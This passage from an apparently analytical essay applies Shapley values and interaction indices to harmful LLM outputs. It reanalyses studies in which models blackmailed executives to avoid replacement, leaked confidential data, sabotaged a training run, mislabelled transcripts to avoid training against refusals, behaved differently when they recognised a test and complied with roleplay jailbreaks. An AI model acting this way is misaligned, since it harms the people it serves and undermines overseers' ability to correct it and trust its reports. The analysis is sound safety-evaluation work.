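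Tsai and colleagues consider their own addition the most natural. It keeps the four original requirements, but so does Shapley-Taylor, which an investigator might prefer if they care about a component's effect in an otherwise clean prompt.

The choice of index can reverse the sign of an interaction. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1 unit, and friction subtracts 0.1 units for every pair. For each pair, Faith-Shap gives −0.091, the Shapley interaction index gives 0, and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1. The Shapley-Taylor score is positive because nobody achieves anything alone, so it divides the whole output of 5.5 units among the pairs. Tsai and colleagues think the negative score is right, since friction makes each pair less productive. But the need for a second worker is also an interaction, and a single score for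 each pair cannot show both effects.

### Finding the few interactions that matter

These indices have mostly been practical only for short inputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, put the usual limit at about 20 components. Their own method handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions have much effect on the output.

SPEX first takes the Fourier transform of the value function. This gives each subset of components a coefficient, which is added if an even number of the subset's members are in the prompt and subtracted if an odd number are. For two components, the pair's coefficient is I/4. Noise in the measurements affects these coefficients less than it affects interaction terms. The interaction term for five components adds and subtracts 32 measured values. If each is a harm rate near 0.5 from 100 outputs, with a standard error of 0.05, the term has a standard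 error of about 0.28.

The search then has three steps:

1. The analyst hides different selections of words or sentences, runs the model on each altered prompt and records a score. A random matrix determines the selections. This causes the coefficients to add up in groups, and because few of them are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient.
2. The analyst repeats the runs with certain components switched from hidden to visible or the reverse. Each switch flips the sign of a coefficient if it affects an odd number of that subset's members. The pattern of flips identifies the subset. The switches follow an error-correcting code, of the sort that engineers use to send messages over noisy lines, so the decoder can identify the subset even if noise corrupts some of the signs.
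3. The algorithm subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other groups that contain it. This can leave another large coefficient on its own, and the search continues until no more turn up.

The result is a short formula that predicts the model's score for any selection of components. Kang and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), and on questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph (DROP). They hid parts of the input at random and measured how much of the variation in the model's output each method could predict. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score components individually. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

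They also used SPEX to study a mistake GPT-4o mini makes on an altered version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among those two words together with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

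The main drawback of SPEX is that it needs many runs, about 20,000 for 100 components. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this by a factor of about ten by using another regularity. Subsets with large coefficients tend to contain smaller subsets that also have large coefficients. To test this, they took the subsets with the largest coefficients, removed one member at a time, and checked whether the smaller subset's coefficient was also among the largest. On film reviews and image captions, it was in over 80% of cases.

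ProxySPEX hides components at random and fits a series of small decision trees to the results, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Trees build large interactions out of smaller ones, so they suit this pattern. The analyst then calculates the coefficients from the trees, without running the language model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

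Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 words and image patches. ProxySPEX predicted the output about 15% to 25% better than a linear model that ignores interactions. Removing the components that ProxySPEX ranked as most influential changed the output over 20% more than removing those the linear model ranked highest. ProxySPEX does worse when large interactions do not contain smaller ones.

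Despite this regularity, the members of a large interaction can have no effect alone. The Fourier coefficients average over contexts, so two pure joint causes also fit the pattern. Their single coefficients are as large as the coefficient for the pair, although both addition scores are zero.

For questions with written answers, both methods measure how likely the model is to produce its original answer. Neither usually measures a harm rate, and doing so would multiply the number of runs.

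Random hiding also works badly for harms with many joint or many redundant causes. Suppose ten malicious emails are each enough to cause a leak. If every email has an even chance of being hidden, all ten are hidden in only one prompt out of 1,024, and the other 1,023 all produce the leak. The analyst would have almost no data on what happens without the emails. If the leak instead required all ten emails, only one prompt in 1,024 would contain them all, and the analyst would have almost no data on the leak.

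### Interactions and small changes of wording

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why trivial edits can change a model's answer. They used AND interactions, which require all their members to be present, and OR interactions, which require at least one. They gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions and made harmless changes to the surrounding text, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". For each version, they broke down the model's score for the correct answer into interactions among the words of the question and options.

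In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the one among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. In general, when an edit changed the answer, about half of the large interactions changed sign, and fewer than 7% kept their sign and roughly their size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most large interactions were unstable.

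Interactions among many words were the least stable. Qin and colleagues also found that models were less sensitive if they were larger, had gone through supervised fine-tuning, used all their parameters for every word, or saw worked examples in the prompt. These factors mainly stabilized the interactions among few words.

Qin and colleagues treat these interactions as the model's internal logic, partly because the terms add up to the model's score for every masked version of the question. That reason is weak, because interaction terms are defined so that they add up correctly for any function. The more informative result is that the largest 3% to 5% of the terms came close to reproducing all the scores, since many functions can't be approximated with so few terms.

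These results are a problem for anyone who wants to explain an output with a list of interactions. If capitalising a word changes most of the list but not the answer, the list describes only one exact wording. Part of the instability may come from the scale, because Qin and colleagues measure log-odds, which can change a lot without changing the answer. An investigator could average the interaction terms over several harmless rewordings and report how much they vary.

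Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, give a reason to trust the smaller interactions more. They tracked interactions while fine-tuning several models. Those that disappeared early in training tended to involve many words, had positive and negative effects that largely cancelled out, and seldom appeared in a second model with a different design. Those that survived involved fewer words and appeared more often in the second model. A report limited to small interactions would therefore probably be more stable, but it would miss a harm that needs five components.

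### Long lists, negative terms and accountability

The obvious objection is that there are too many possible terms. With n components there are 2ⁿ − 1 besides the baseline, or 1,023 for ten components. Defenders can answer that most are close to zero. According to Zhang and colleagues, 50 to 150 interactions usually matter for one input. But 150 interactions are still a lot to read, and the SPEX and ProxySPEX papers both acknowledge that people find interactions hard to interpret. Reporting interactions works best when the investigator can group the prompt into three or four components, but a plain table of harm rates then contains the same information as the list of interactions.

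Negative terms can also mislead readers. The −2 for the three forged documents only corrects for overlap among the pairs, but a reader could think it means that the documents together reduce harm. The problem is worse with ten redundant emails, which produce 1,023 terms, each either 1 or −1. Allowing OR interactions replaces them all with a single term of 1.

An OR interaction amounts to starting from the full prompt and measuring what removals do. Measured this way, the redundant emails have no separate effects and one joint effect, while the joint causes have separate effects of 1 each and an overlap of −1. "What each component does alone" therefore depends on whether components are added to an empty prompt or removed from a full one. Listing interactions avoids dividing the harm but still requires this choice, and a careful analyst would state which prompt they started from.

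The last objection is that a list of combinations doesn't tell an investigator whom to hold responsible. In the mailbox example with joint causes, the report would attribute the whole leak to the combination, which doesn't help someone who has to divide a bill between the developer and the stranger.

Defenders can accept this and say that the division is a separate decision, which people should make in the open. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures*, do it in two stages. They first estimate why a smoker with asbestos exposure developed lung cancer, assuming that neither exposure ever prevents the disease:

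| Explanation of the cancer | Probability |
|---|---|
| it needed both exposures | 71.0% |
| it needed smoking only | 14.2% |
| it needed asbestos only | 7.8% |
| either exposure was enough | 4.4% |
| it would have occurred anyway | 2.6% |

Pearce and Greenland showed that disease rates alone cannot determine how many cases needed both exposures. Luo and colleagues therefore also use a statistical model and data on a second outcome that may appear after the cancer.

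When they then assign responsibility, they split the first and fourth rows equally between the tobacco company and the asbestos company. This gives 51.8% for smoking and 45.5% for asbestos, although they swap the two totals in their text. They offer no data for the equal split, and no data could support it.

Their final shares equal the Shapley values. Under their assumption, a component's Shapley value is the probability that the cancer needed it alone plus half the combined probability of the two shared rows. An analyst could have calculated that from the four disease rates, without the second outcome. The extra work produced the table, which a court could use to treat cancers that needed both exposures differently from cancers that either would have caused. The court could not recover the table from the two shares.

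## Whether causes interact in recorded harmful outputs

The four views give different results in practice only if causes interact strongly, because removal scores, addition scores and Shapley values agree when the interaction term is zero. Only a few experiments on harmful behaviour have measured the harm rate for every combination of components, but others have measured enough combinations to bound the interaction term.

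### A threat and a goal conflict

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers, each as an email assistant at a fictional firm. The assistant could read the firm's mail and send messages without approval. In one scenario, the mail revealed that an executive was having an affair, which the assistant could use for blackmail.

Anthropic varied two factors. One was the threat that a new model would replace the assistant later that day. The other was a conflict between a goal in the assistant's instructions, such as serving American interests, and the company's new direction. In the threat-only condition, the instructions contained no goal and the replacement had the same priorities as the assistant. Each rate comes from 100 outputs.

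With neither factor, no model blackmailed anyone. The last column below is the attributable fraction of the goal conflict, calculated from the other two:

| Model | Both factors | Threat only | Fraction attributable to the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 28% |
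| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 16% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | undefined |

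The threat alone led 12 of the 16 models to blackmail at least once, and six of them did so in more than half of the runs. Deleting the goal conflict from the prompt would have prevented a tenth of Claude Opus 4's blackmail and all of GPT-4.1's. An attributable fraction therefore depends on both the prompt and the model.

Anthropic's main report gives rates for the goal conflict alone from a second scenario, in which the assistant could leak confidential blueprints to a rival firm. All 16 models leaked them in some runs, from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and both Gemini models. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 3.6, DeepSeek-R1 and both Gemini models leaked in more than half of runs with only the conflict and blackmailed in more than half with only the threat. GPT-4.1 leaked in 99% of runs with only the conflict but did not blackmail with only the threat.

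A leak rate can't stand in for a blackmail rate, but the blackmail figures limit the interaction term even so. Since the rate with neither factor is zero,

I = [v(both) − v(threat)] − v(conflict)

The bracket is the removal score of the conflict. Since v(conflict) cannot be negative, I is at most that score. For Claude Opus 4 the score is 10 points, so I is negative if the conflict alone produces blackmail in more than 10% of runs. The two factors are therefore at best weak joint causes for this model and may be largely redundant. For GPT-4.1, I is at most 80 points, so the two factors could be almost pure joint causes.

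A developer deciding whether to delete the goal from Claude Opus 4's instructions already knows that this would reduce the blackmail rate from 96% to 86%. The Shapley value of the conflict also depends on the missing rate, so it could be anywhere from 5 to 55 percentage points.

The change to that prompt that most reduced blackmail was an addition, which no score for the prompt's existing components could have suggested. When Anthropic added direct instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, blackmail by Claude Opus 4 fell from 96% to 37%, and leaks fell from 96% to 75%. Deleting the threat instead would have cut leaks to 57%, so the instructions were the better remedy only for blackmail.

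### Joint causes in smaller models

In April 2026, researchers repeated the blackmail scenario on seven smaller models, again with 100 runs per condition. They ran three of these models under all four combinations of the two factors:

| Factors present | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| conflict only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| threat only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
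| both | 28% | 18% | 3% |

This is close to the idealised mailbox with joint causes, except that the pair produces the harm in only some of the runs. For Gemma, the interaction term is 28 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 27 points out of a total rise of 28. With 100 runs per condition, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 18 to 36 points, so the interaction is very unlikely to be due to chance. For Llama, the whole pattern comes from three runs, which chance could easily produce.

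The scores for Gemma differ about as much as they can:

| Score | Goal conflict | Threat | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| removal score | 27 points | 28 points | 55 points |
| attributable fraction | 96% | 100% | 196% |
| addition score | 0 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| Shapley value | 13.5 points | 14.5 points | 28 points |

Someone using the removal scores would delete either factor, with a slight preference for the threat, and the blackmail would stop or nearly stop. That preference has no practical importance because it comes from a single run. Someone using the addition scores would see little reason to delete anything. The Shapley values for the two factors are almost equal, which is reasonable as a ranking, but a reader who took the threat's 14.5 points as the benefit of deleting it would expect blackmail in 13.5% of runs afterwards, whereas the measured rate was zero.

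Deleting either the goal or the news of a replacement works, so a developer can choose the easier one. That is probably the goal, because the developer writes it, whereas the news reaches the assistant through its mail.

Gemma's written reasoning gives some idea of the threat's effect. When both factors were present, 95% of its responses mentioned using the affair as leverage. With only the conflict present, 90% still mentioned it, but the model never did it. These percentages are rough because they come from a keyword search.

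They also tried a third component, a few lines permitting the assistant to use personal information and any strategy it liked. This raised blackmail from 28% to 61% for Gemma and from 18% to 68% for Ministral. But the threat and the conflict were present in both comparisons, so we can't tell from these rates whether the permissive lines would have done nothing by themselves or would have been enough without one of the other factors.

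### Newer models

The same project's May 2026 sequel covered 22 models from nine developers. DeepSeek Chat, one of the 22, falls between Gemma and Claude Opus 4. It blackmailed in 72% of runs with both the conflict and the threat, and in 24% with only the threat. Removing the conflict would therefore prevent two thirds of its blackmail. The interaction could be as large as 48 percentage points if the conflict has no effect on its own.

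Several newer models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7) blackmailed in 0% or 1% of runs, even when the instructions permitted every strategy or stated that nobody would review the assistant's actions. This left little or no harm to divide among the causes. If the harm rate is zero throughout, every removal score, addition score and Shapley value is zero, and the attributable fraction is undefined (zero divided by zero). An investigator could mistake these zeros for evidence that the threat and the conflict are harmless in general.

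Other new models still misbehaved often, and how much an instruction helped depended on the scenario. A safety instruction lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's blackmail rate from 99% to 64% and its leak rate from 54% to 12%. In a third scenario, in which the assistant could cancel an emergency call and let an executive die, the rate fell from 91% to between 10% and 13%. A developer who measured only blackmail would have badly underestimated the instruction's effect in the other two scenarios.

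*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also notes substantial progress on the original blackmail tests and reports other failures. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training run it objected to in 11 of 20 simulations. Most of the results are frequencies of a behavior in one fixed scenario, so they cannot show whether causes interact. However, one experiment changed a single passage of the prompt at a time.

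In that experiment, a model acting as a judge read a transcript in which another model had refused an instruction, and had to label whether that model complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". The judge's prompt included a sentence stating that developers would use transcripts labeled "non-compliant" to train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. Without the sentence about training, it did so in 27.8%. When the prompt kept that sentence but added a stricter definition of compliance, it did so in 6.7%.

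We can treat the sentence and the loose definition as two causes of the false labels:

| Change to the prompt | Fall in wrong labels | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| delete the sentence about training | 57.8 points | 68% |
| replace the loose definition with a strict one | 78.9 points | 92% |

The fractions add up to 160%, so the rates pass VanderWeele and Richardson's test for joint causes. The excess is 85.6 − 27.8 − 6.7 = 51.1 points, so at least half of all the calls produced a wrong label that either change alone would have prevented. The test doesn't require the fourth rate, for a prompt with neither cause. The sampling error is larger than it would be for 90 independent calls, because the calls cover only 18 transcripts, but the excess is also large.

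A developer who relied on the removal scores would tighten the definition. That change made wrong labels rare, but Claude Mythos Preview then returned no usable label in 75.6% of calls and the correct label in only about 18%. Lynch and colleagues found that most of the Claude judges' responses without a usable label were deliberate refusals. With the same change, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 92.2% correctly. Because a harm rate measures only harm, a change can get a good removal score even if it makes the system useless.

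### Components that cancel out

A negative interaction term does not have to mean that two components are redundant causes. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, gave four models records containing invented personal data and requests to disclose them. The prompt described the recipient either as a person or as an AI agent, and asked for the answer either in plain text or in JSON, a structured format that software can read. The models leaked protected data at these rates:

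| Recipient | Plain text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| person | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| AI agent | 94.8% | 83.1% |

With a human recipient and plain text as the baseline, the interaction term is 83.1 − 94.8 − 82.6 + 83.3 = −11.0 points. Describing the recipient as an AI agent raised leaks in plain text, and JSON almost completely cancelled that rise. The paper's table lists 11.7 for the interaction, but that is the effect of JSON when the recipient is an agent.

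For the prompt with both components, the scores are:

| Score | AI recipient | JSON | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| removal score | +0.5 | −11.7 | −11.2 |
| addition score | +11.5 | −0.7 | +10.8 |
| Shapley value | +6.0 | −6.2 | −0.2 |

The Shapley values sum to the tiny total change and identify JSON as protective. They also make removing the AI recipient look useful, but removing it from this prompt would lower leaks by only half a point. The removal scores correctly favor keeping both the recipient and the JSON. If the system answered in plain text, though, changing the recipient would lower leaks by 11.5 points.

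When calculated separately for each model, the interaction term also varies widely: −32.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, −13.5 for GPT-4o, 0 for Mistral Large and +3.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Llama estimate is the largest but also the least certain, because El Yagoubi and colleagues found no significant effect of the recipient when they retested Llama under tighter controls. The leak rates are high because the requests were deliberately adversarial. A non-adversarial evaluation found a leak rate of 12%, and the components might interact quite differently under those conditions.

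### Three segments around a harmful request

With three components, the interaction of two can depend on the third. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, placed up to three segments of text around a harmful request and measured how often models complied. Here the segments are simply A, B and C. The rates below are averages over three small open models, 457 requests and four versions of the segments:

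| Segments present | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| none | 13.9% |
| A | 17.7% |
| B | 19.3% |
| C | 26.4% |
| A and B | 50.5% |
| A and C | 50.9% |
| B and C | 65.8% |
| A, B and C | 80.2% |

The three segments together raise the harm rate by 66.3 points. All eight rates are available, so we can calculate every score:

| Score (points) | A | B | C | Sum | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| removal score | 14.4 | 29.3 | 29.7 | 73.4 | 111% |
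| addition score | 3.8 | 5.4 | 12.5 | 21.7 | 33% |
| Shapley value | 15.4 | 23.6 | 27.4 | 66.3 | 100% |

(The Shapley values don't quite add up because of rounding.)

The removal scores come much closer to the total than they did for Gemma, but the segments still interact considerably. The interaction terms are +27.4 for A and B, +20.7 for A and C, +34.0 for B and C, and −37.5 for all three. This is hard to see from the removal scores alone, which nearly add up to the total because the positive pair terms and the negative triple term largely offset each other.

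The interaction between B and C depends on whether A is present. Without A, it is +34.0 points, so B and C are partly joint causes. With A, it is 80.2 − 50.5 − 50.9 + 17.7 = −3.5 points, so they are close to independent. As with the three forged documents, the negative triple term only corrects for overlap among the pairs.

All three scores rank C first and A last, so an investigator who could delete only one segment would choose C under any of them. Deleting C would lower the harm rate to 50.5%, and deleting B would lower it to 50.9%. Only the removal scores give B and C nearly equal values.

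The scores do worse as a guide to deleting two segments. If we subtract two removal scores, or two Shapley values, from the full rate, we get predictions that are all too high:

| Segments deleted | Predicted from removal scores | Predicted from Shapley values | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 36.5% | 41.3% | 26.4% |
| A and C | 36.1% | 37.5% | 19.3% |
| B and C | 21.2% | 29.3% | 17.7% |

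Once C is gone, deleting B or A next gives similar measured rates, 17.7% and 19.3% respectively, although B looks far better from the removal scores. Deleting A lowers the rate by 14.4 points when the rest of the prompt is intact, but by 31.2 points once C is gone. A developer who deletes components one at a time should therefore measure again after each deletion.

These calculations take every label at face value. Chowdhury and colleagues sorted the outputs into refusals, harmful compliance and a third group that was neither, and marked some judgments as uncertain. They also calculated how far five results could move if every output in the third group, and every uncertain judgment, might belong in another category. This analysis adds a fourth model, so its estimates differ slightly from those above:

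| Quantity (points) | Estimate from recorded labels | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|
| effect of adding B to C | +38.4 | +9.9 to +57.2 |
| effect of adding C to B | +53.7 | +17.9 to +66.1 |
| effect of adding A to B and C | +12.4 | −26.5 to +46.3 |
| interaction of B and C without A | +35.0 | −10.2 to +64.4 |
| interaction of B and C with A | −9.2 | −76.3 to +53.5 |

Both interactions could be positive or negative. Better labels would settle the signs, but more requests would not, because the sampling error alone is small, with 95% intervals of 32.9 to 37.0 points for the first interaction and −11.4 to −6.9 for the second. If only the third group's labels are in doubt, the first interaction stays positive, between 11.4 and 51.8 points, but the second could still have either sign.

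The worst case is very pessimistic because it requires the doubtful labels to be wrong in whichever direction does the most damage. Still, an interaction term adds and subtracts four rates, and errors in all of them can accumulate, whereas the effect of a single deletion involves only two. In a prompt that contains B and C but not A, deleting either one lowers the harm rate however the doubtful outputs are classified. Advice to delete B or C from that prompt is therefore safer than any statement about how they interact. The benefit of deleting A from the full prompt, however, does not hold under every classification.

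### From simulations to deployed systems

The blackmail scenarios were built to produce harm, which can distort the scores as well as the rates. Anthropic repeatedly revised its prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. It also removed the harmless ways an assistant could reach its goal, for instance by making the rest of the board unreachable. Anthropic acknowledges that real assistants usually have more options, and that placing the affair and the shutdown so close together may have prompted models to connect them.

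*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) explains why tuning a prompt to produce misbehaviour can mislead an investigator about its causes. Suppose a researcher rewrites a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, then deletes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. The researcher may have found wording that happens to work only in that exact prompt. Almost any edit might then lower the rate of misbehaviour, even one that left the threat in place.

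Tuning the scenario on the full prompt raises v(all) more than the other rates. This inflates every removal score and, when there are two factors, the interaction term as well. The problem is probably smaller for Gemma than for Claude Opus 4, since Anthropic did not tune the scenario on Gemma.

To reduce this bias, Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted their scenarios using randomly chosen models and combinations of factors. They then varied 12 factors independently across 11 scenarios and 23 models, and collected more than 600,000 outputs. The factors with the largest effects included instructions to pursue a goal, conflicts over goals, instructions about acting independently, and explicit warnings against misbehaviour.

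Their statistical model gives each of the 12 factors its own effect on the odds of misbehaviour and includes no interactions between them. It can still imply large interactions in the harm rate. If the rate is 1% with neither of two factors present, and each factor multiplies the odds by ten, the rate is about 9% with either factor and 50% with both, so the interaction term is about 33 percentage points. We should therefore expect some interaction in the harm rate whenever strong causes act on a rare harm, even if neither cause changes the other's effect on the odds.

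A factor's effect can also depend on the starting prompt. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) compares two experiments on Qwen3-235B that changed one factor at a time from different baselines. In the stricter one, the environment immediately blocked misaligned actions. The model misbehaved in 79.7% of runs at that baseline and in 62.8% when the agent was liable for the results. Making the agent liable lowered misbehaviour from both baselines, but the effects of some other factors depended on how strict the feedback was. The experiments did not test a company's real prompt, which would be another baseline.

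Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being evaluated. This comparison is observational, because the model's own conclusions determined the groups. Lynch and colleagues mention a consistent result from an intervention on a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing its internal representations of being evaluated raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. A rate of zero in a simulation may therefore depend on the model being able to recognise that it is in a simulation, and so may any interaction terms calculated from that rate.

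People who build a simulation choose how often the causes occur together, so its results don't show how often they do in real use. For Gemma, a conflicting goal raised the blackmail rate by 27 percentage points when the model was also threatened with replacement, and had no measured effect otherwise. If everything else matched the simulation, but only one in 10,000 deployed assistants with such a goal learned that it was about to be replaced, the goal would raise their average blackmail rate by 0.0027 percentage points. To estimate how much harm the goal causes in practice, a developer would need to count how often such threats appear in real mailboxes.

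## How the analyst's choices change the scores

Before those experiments, the investigators had to decide which text to treat as one component, what to replace it with, how to express the outcome and how many outputs to sample. Each decision can change a score, and sometimes its sign, even when the model and the full prompt stay the same.

### How much text counts as one component

In the mailbox with joint causes, the developer's instruction and the stranger's email each have a Shapley value of one half. If the email has three sentences, all of which are needed for the leak, and the analyst treats each sentence as a component, then the instruction and the three sentences each get one quarter. The email's total rises to three quarters, whereas sending extra copies of it lowered the stranger's share. The instruction's removal score stays at 1, because deleting the instruction leaves the same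 prompt however the analyst divides up the rest.

Zheng and colleagues examine the same mismatch between words and phrases. They give a phrase its own score, which counts only the interactions that involve every word in it:

score of phrase S = sum over all sets T that contain S of (|S| / |T|) × d(T)

Here d(T) is the interaction term for the set T, and the phrase gets a fraction of d(T) equal to its share of the words in T. OR interactions add to the score in the same way.

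For example, a four-word sentence might have three interactions, each with a value of 1: one among all four words, one between the first two, and one among the last three. The first word's Shapley value is 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75 and the second's is 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.08, for a total of 1.83. Scored as a single phrase, the same two words get 2/4 + 1 = 1.5. The difference of 1/3 is the second word's share of the interaction that leaves out the first word, as Zheng and colleagues' theorem about such partial interactions predicts.

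Recalculating the Shapley values with the phrase as a single component gives yet another value, 1.67. So the theorem explains the gap for the phrase score that Zheng and colleagues define, but not the change when an analyst regroups the components and reapplies the ordinary formula. In the mailbox example, no interaction involves only part of the email, yet grouping its sentences into one component lowers the email's Shapley value from three quarters to one half.

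They also measure whether a model treats a phrase as a unit. They take all the interactions that involve any of its words, ignore their signs, and calculate the proportion of the words' combined share that comes from interactions containing the whole phrase. For "mesmerizing performances" in a film review, the proportion was 74% in the language model BERT and 75% in LLaMA. For "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in two, it was 43% in BERT. This is a sensible check on a grouping, but it requires the model's output for every subset of words, and they limited each sentence to ten words.

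A component can also contain more than its label suggests. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five parts of an AI agent's prompt: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The study measured the quality of the agent's answers, not harm. For Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several Wikipedia articles, tool use had a Shapley value of 0.177 on a scale from 0 to 1, far above the other four. But the tool-use text also told the agent how to submit an answer, and prompts without that text gave no such instructions. As Liu acknowledges, the score therefore combines the effects of the search tool and the submission instructions. Separating them would double the number of combinations to 64.

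The particular change being considered determines the unit. If a filter would block whole emails, the component is the email. Its removal score doesn't depend on how the analyst groups the other inputs, but its Shapley value does, so choosing the email as the unit isn't enough to determine its share.

### What removal puts in a component's place

Deleting text shortens the prompt and shifts the position of everything after it, so many methods replace the text instead. Qin and colleagues note that every way of masking has weaknesses, and they replace each hidden word with a mask token. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces all the tokens under study with end-of-sequence tokens and divides the resulting change among them, so its scores hold only relative to that masked prompt. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead drops the information that a token contributes to the probability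 of the response. This amounts to averaging over the words that might have been there, which treats the word as unknown rather than absent.

The substitute used to hide a passage can change a model's output more than the loss of the passage does. *OmniTrace* (2026) tested ways of hiding a passage from models that accept text, images, audio and video. Replacing a random text passage with blank tokens lowered the log-probability of the response by 0.03 nats per token, which means that the probability of each token fell by about 3%. Replacing every token of the passage with the same average embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model) lowered the log-probability by 1.70 nats per token, a fall of about 82% in probability, whichever passage was hidden. A removal score calculated with the average embedding would mostly measure the model's reaction to strange input. For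 audio and video, the two substitutes gave similar results.

Filler that looks neutral can change a model's score. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) tested the effect of placing a single underscore before the sum "3+2=". The score was the model's probability of answering "5", with its probability for the sum alone set to 1. The underscore had no clear effect on Mistral-7B but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score by 0.23 on average. An analyst who used underscores to hide text from GPT-OSS-20B would therefore be introducing another cause of its output.

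Padding can test whether a component matters only because it makes the prompt longer. In Liu's comparison, prompts with two and four real components scored 0.198 and 0.177, while equally long prompts of meaningless text scored 0.031 and 0.024. Liu concludes that length does not explain why extra components made the agent worse. However, the padded prompts scored about as badly as the bare model, so they apparently lacked the tool too. A test of that explanation would need to compare tool use plus another component with tool use plus padding of the same length.

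Asserting the opposite is a larger change than deletion or padding. In the runs without a threat, Anthropic swapped the news that a new model would replace the assistant for very clear emails stating that no replacement would happen, whatever direction the company took. Suppose a model blackmails in 60% of runs with the threat, 20% when the emails don't mention replacement, and 0% when they rule it out. The threat's removal score is then 40 points compared with emails that don't mention replacement, and 60 points compared with emails that rule it out. The 40-point score is useful to someone who could keep the news out of the assistant's mail, and the 60-point score to someone who could send a reassuring message.

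The choice between reassuring and silent emails also affects the interaction term. The runs with only a goal conflict included the reassuring emails, which may have prevented some blackmail. If they did, and if there would still be no blackmail with silent emails and neither the threat nor the conflict, then using reassuring emails instead of silent ones makes the threat and the conflict look more like joint causes.

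Removing the goal conflict also changed several things at once: the assistant's instructions, the company's plans and the description of the replacement model. Its removal score therefore measures the combined effect of these edits. To measure the effect of the developer's instruction alone, an investigator would have to delete that instruction and leave the emails as they were.

### Points, ratios and log-odds

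Suppose the harm rate is 10% with neither of two components, 30% with either one alone, and 60% with both. The interaction term is 60 − 30 − 30 + 10 = +10 points, so the two components together raise the harm rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. On the log-odds scale, which many statistical models use, the interaction is slightly negative.

The odds of harm are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. At a rate of 10% they are 1/9, or 0.11, and at 30% they are 3/7, or 0.43, so the first component multiplies the odds by 3.86. If the second component multiplied them by 3.86 again, they would reach 1.65, which is a rate of 62.3%. The measured rate of 60% has odds of 1.5, a little lower. The interaction in log-odds is

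ln(1.5) − 2 × ln(3/7) + ln(1/9) = −0.10

Multiplying the odds by a given factor changes the probability much more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. The rise from 30% to 60% therefore covers more percentage points than the rise from 10% to 30%, although it multiplies the odds by slightly less. A third scale, the ratio of the rates, gives another result:

| Scale | Joint rate if there were no interaction | Interaction at 60% |
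|---|---|---|
| percentage points | 30 + 30 − 10 = 50% | +10 points |
| log-odds | 62.3% | −0.10 |
| ratio of rates | 30 × 30 / 10 = 90% | 60/90 = 0.67 (1 means none) |

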